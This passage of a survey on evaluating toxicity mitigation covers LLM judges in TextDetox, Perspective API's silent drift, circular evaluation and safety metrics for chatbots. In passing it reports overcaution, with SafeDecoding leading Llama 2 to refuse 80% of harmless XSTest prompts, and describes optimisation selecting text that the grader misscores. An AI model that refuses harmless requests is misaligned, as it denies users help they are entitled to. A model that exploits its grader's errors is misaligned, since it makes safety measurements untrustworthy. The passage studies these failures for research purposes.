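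The likelihood method in the table is Pauli and colleagues' own, and it works without training data. A language model reads the original with three different instructions: rewrite it in the new style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. For each word of the rewrite, the program takes the highest of the three probabilities, and the score is the average of their logarithms:

C = (1/n) Σ ln max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat)

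Suppose the original is the rude complaint about a late parcel. With invented numbers, "parcel" might have a probability of 0.9 under the instruction "repeat", and "please" 0.3 under "rewrite politely", while "refund" has only 0.001 under any instruction. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.1, −1.2 and −6.9, so "refund", which the writer never mentioned, lowers the score the most. The method failed on sentiment, where its correlation with human ratings was close to zero.

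These results seem to conflict with the nine-language study, in which weighted similarity beat prompted judges in six languages. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Pauli and colleagues told their judge which style change to expect, while Protasov and colleagues asked only whether the two texts meant the same thing. Their data also came from real systems, where more similar rewrites tend to be better.

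### When a model is the judge

For its second 2025 leaderboard, TextDetox used the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to score content and toxicity on 100 sentences per language. The change helped systems that reword freely. In English, o3-mini had a J of 0.688 under the automatic metrics, below the mT0 baseline's 0.727. Under the model judge, its J was 0.893, which tied for first place and beat the human rewrites' 0.846. Most of the difference comes from o3-mini's content score, which was 0.768 by cosine similarity and 0.995 by the judge.

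Copying the input unchanged scores lower with the model judge, but still averages 0.432 in the nine older languages. The judge rightly gives it full marks for content, and gives it 0.5 for toxicity because the two texts are equally toxic. That 0.5 is an odd score for a system that removes no toxicity, and it was enough to put copying (0.429) well ahead of a system that translates into English, detoxifies and translates back (0.254) in the six newer languages.

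The judge's training data included no Hebrew, and its Hebrew results are hard to trust. It classified only 58% of the human rewrites as preserving the meaning, compared with 91% of GemDetox's. The people who wrote the Hebrew rewrites may have changed too much, or the judge may be inaccurate in Hebrew.

The surprising French result, in which the judge seemed to score GemDetox far above the human rewrites, is probably a clerical error. PAN's results page and Dang and D'Elia's paper list the human rewrites' French score as 0.724, but the detailed tables by Dementieva and colleagues list it as 0.888 and give 0.724 as the Tatar score. The page therefore seems to have some human scores in the wrong columns. With the corrected scores, GemDetox matched the human rewrites in French and trailed them by 0.23 in Tatar and 0.12 in Hinglish. The uncorrected scores put the Tatar and Hinglish gaps at almost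 0.3 each.

### A toxicity score that changed without notice

Perspective API has been the standard grader for generation. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, 18 of which criticise it. Of the other 223, 83 compare it with other detectors, 50 use it to measure online discussion, 29 to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models.

Jigsaw retrained the model behind Perspective API from time to time. Slurs and coded language change, so updates were reasonable, but users could not choose a version and often received no notice. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old text. Rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 reduced the number of prompts labelled toxic from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and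 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The paper reports a net fall of 49%, though its counts give 46%.

The most toxic sentences changed most. Only 5,228 full sentences still scored at least 0.75, down from 25,000.

Such changes can reorder models whose output hasn't changed. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, had tested 37 language models for toxicity. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved output when the benchmark was about six months old. Thirteen models' scores changed on HELM's main toxicity measure, which led to 24 changes in rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd because its share of toxic output fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

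The drift also makes new methods look better when researchers copy baselines from old papers, as happened with the 2021 figures for DExperts. Rescoring the saved text from one method published only months earlier lowered its expected maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. A team that used the old figure as its baseline could report an improvement of almost ten percentage points even if its own method were no better.

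Prompts need to be rescored along with their continuations. Many prompts that counted as toxic in 2020 now count as mild, and they tend to produce milder continuations. Keeping them in the "toxic" group makes models look safer than they would if the prompts were rescored too.

Even a fixed version of Perspective API would have had serious gaps. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which it systematically missed implicit hate, which depends on background knowledge and may contain no rude words. It also labelled replies that oppose hate speech as hateful. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Its F1 score for detecting political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress was at most 0.33 at any threshold.

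The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult in the third paragraph of a chatbot's answer would not affect the score. Jigsaw adjusted the scale on an artificial set of half toxic and half non-toxic text, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of readers would find the text toxic.

The service closes on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not offer direct help moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare a new classifier with the old one on those texts, but they won't be able to use the old one to score a new model's output.

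Perspective API has no obvious replacement. Detoxify, the most common open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's own competition data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective API's eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the model behind it, which would repeat the problem. Guard models such as Llama Guard have downloadable weights, so a researcher can keep one version. However, their definition of harm depends on the prompt, so two teams with different prompts are applying different definitions.

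### Circular evaluation

An evaluation is circular when the tool that guides, trains or filters a model also grades it. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are hateful, and a classifier detects 70 of them but misses the 30 that use polite language. A developer uses the classifier as a filter and has the model regenerate each rejected answer until it passes. If the same classifier then grades the result, the measured rate of hateful answers falls from 7% to zero, but the actual rate falls from 10% to about 3.2%, because 30 of every 930 answers that pass are hateful.

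The filter works in this example, but the test overestimates its effect and misses exactly the cases the filter can't handle. Stronger optimisation makes this worse, because a system that searches many candidates for the best score will tend to select text that the grader scores incorrectly.

False alarms cause the same problem. If the classifier wrongly treats "I am a gay man" as toxic, a filter removes harmless sentences like it from the training data. A model that has learned to avoid the subject then gets a better toxicity score, and the test does not reveal the loss. Hartmann and colleagues point out that researchers used Perspective API both to choose training text and to grade the models trained on it.

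Several results from other methods are partly circular in the same way, including those for ARGS, the value filter and Korbak and colleagues' labelled training text. GemDetox's win is too, because it chose its candidates by J. But it dropped only about one place among the competing systems when a model judged the outputs instead, which suggests that most of its advantage was real.

An independent grader's mistakes are less likely to coincide with those of the system under test, though the grader is not necessarily more accurate. Two classifiers trained on the same comments are not very independent, even if they come from different companies.

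### Four rates for a chatbot

J is no use for evaluating a chatbot that is supposed to replace dangerous answers, because it rewards similarity to the draft, and a good replacement may share almost nothing with it. Researchers instead report how often answers are unsafe, how often the chatbot refuses, how helpful its answers are, and how often a safety system changes an answer that was already safe. Each of these measures is easy to improve if the others are allowed to get worse.

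The figures in this example are invented. The prompts are the same for every system and most of them are harmless.

| System | Unsafe answers | Harmless prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered well | Safe answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4% | 2% | 93% | 0% |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Filter A | 1% | 3% | 91% | 30% |
| Filter B | 1% | 12% | 83% | 12% |

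A system that refuses everything scores best if we count only unsafe answers, and one with no protection scores best if we count only unnecessary interventions. The two filters are equally safe, and B leaves more safe answers alone, but A is clearly the better product because most of its changes replace one good answer with another, while most of B's replace a good answer with a refusal.

The last column still matters for A. Every change can introduce a mistake, and the value filter turned a safe answer about drugs into an unsafe one. A high rate of needless changes also raises costs and makes a chatbot's behaviour harder to predict. Helpfulness scores may not reflect this if the average answer remains about as good as before.

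Evaluations need to count refusals separately for harmful and harmless prompts, because refusing is often acceptable when the prompt is harmful but a failure when it is harmless. With SafeDecoding, Llama 2 refused 80% of XSTest's harmless questions, which is the method's main drawback and would not have shown up in a test on harmful prompts alone.

The meaning of an unsafe rate also depends on the mix of prompts. A rate of 1% is alarming if the prompts are ordinary homework questions, but fairly good if they are all jailbreak attempts. Helpfulness scores depend on the mix too, since a judge may reasonably prefer a refusal to a detailed answer about making a weapon.

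### What a sound test needs

The grader should not have been used to build the system, whether to label training data, guide decoding or choose among candidates. Preferably, it comes from another model family and was trained on different data. If a team can't avoid using the same grader for building and evaluation, it can at least score the results with a second one and report where the two disagree.

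People should then rate a random sample of the output without knowing which system produced it. The sample has to include text that the automatic grader passed, so that raters can find unsafe text it missed. Raters also need the user's question and, for medical or legal advice, enough knowledge to recognise a mistake. A few hundred ratings are enough to catch a grader that is badly wrong, but not to rule out rare harm. If raters find no unsafe answers among 200, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

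Harmless test inputs show what a safety system breaks. For a chatbot, these are ordinary prompts and harmless prompts that contain alarming words, like those in XSTest. Rewriters should be tested on harmless text too. TextDetox gives its systems only toxic sentences, so a rewriter that also mangles polite ones would lose no points. Adding neutral sentences in several dialects, and sentences that mention minority groups, would reveal that problem. Deliberately inserted mistakes, like those used by Pauli and colleagues, can test the content score itself.

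The classifier must stay the same throughout a comparison. With an open model, researchers can ensure this by saving the exact weights, prompt and threshold. With an online service, they can only record the date and rescore every system at the same time. Pozzobon and colleagues suggest that public benchmarks keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores have changed, the older models need new scores too, which is possible only if researchers have saved and published their systems' outputs.
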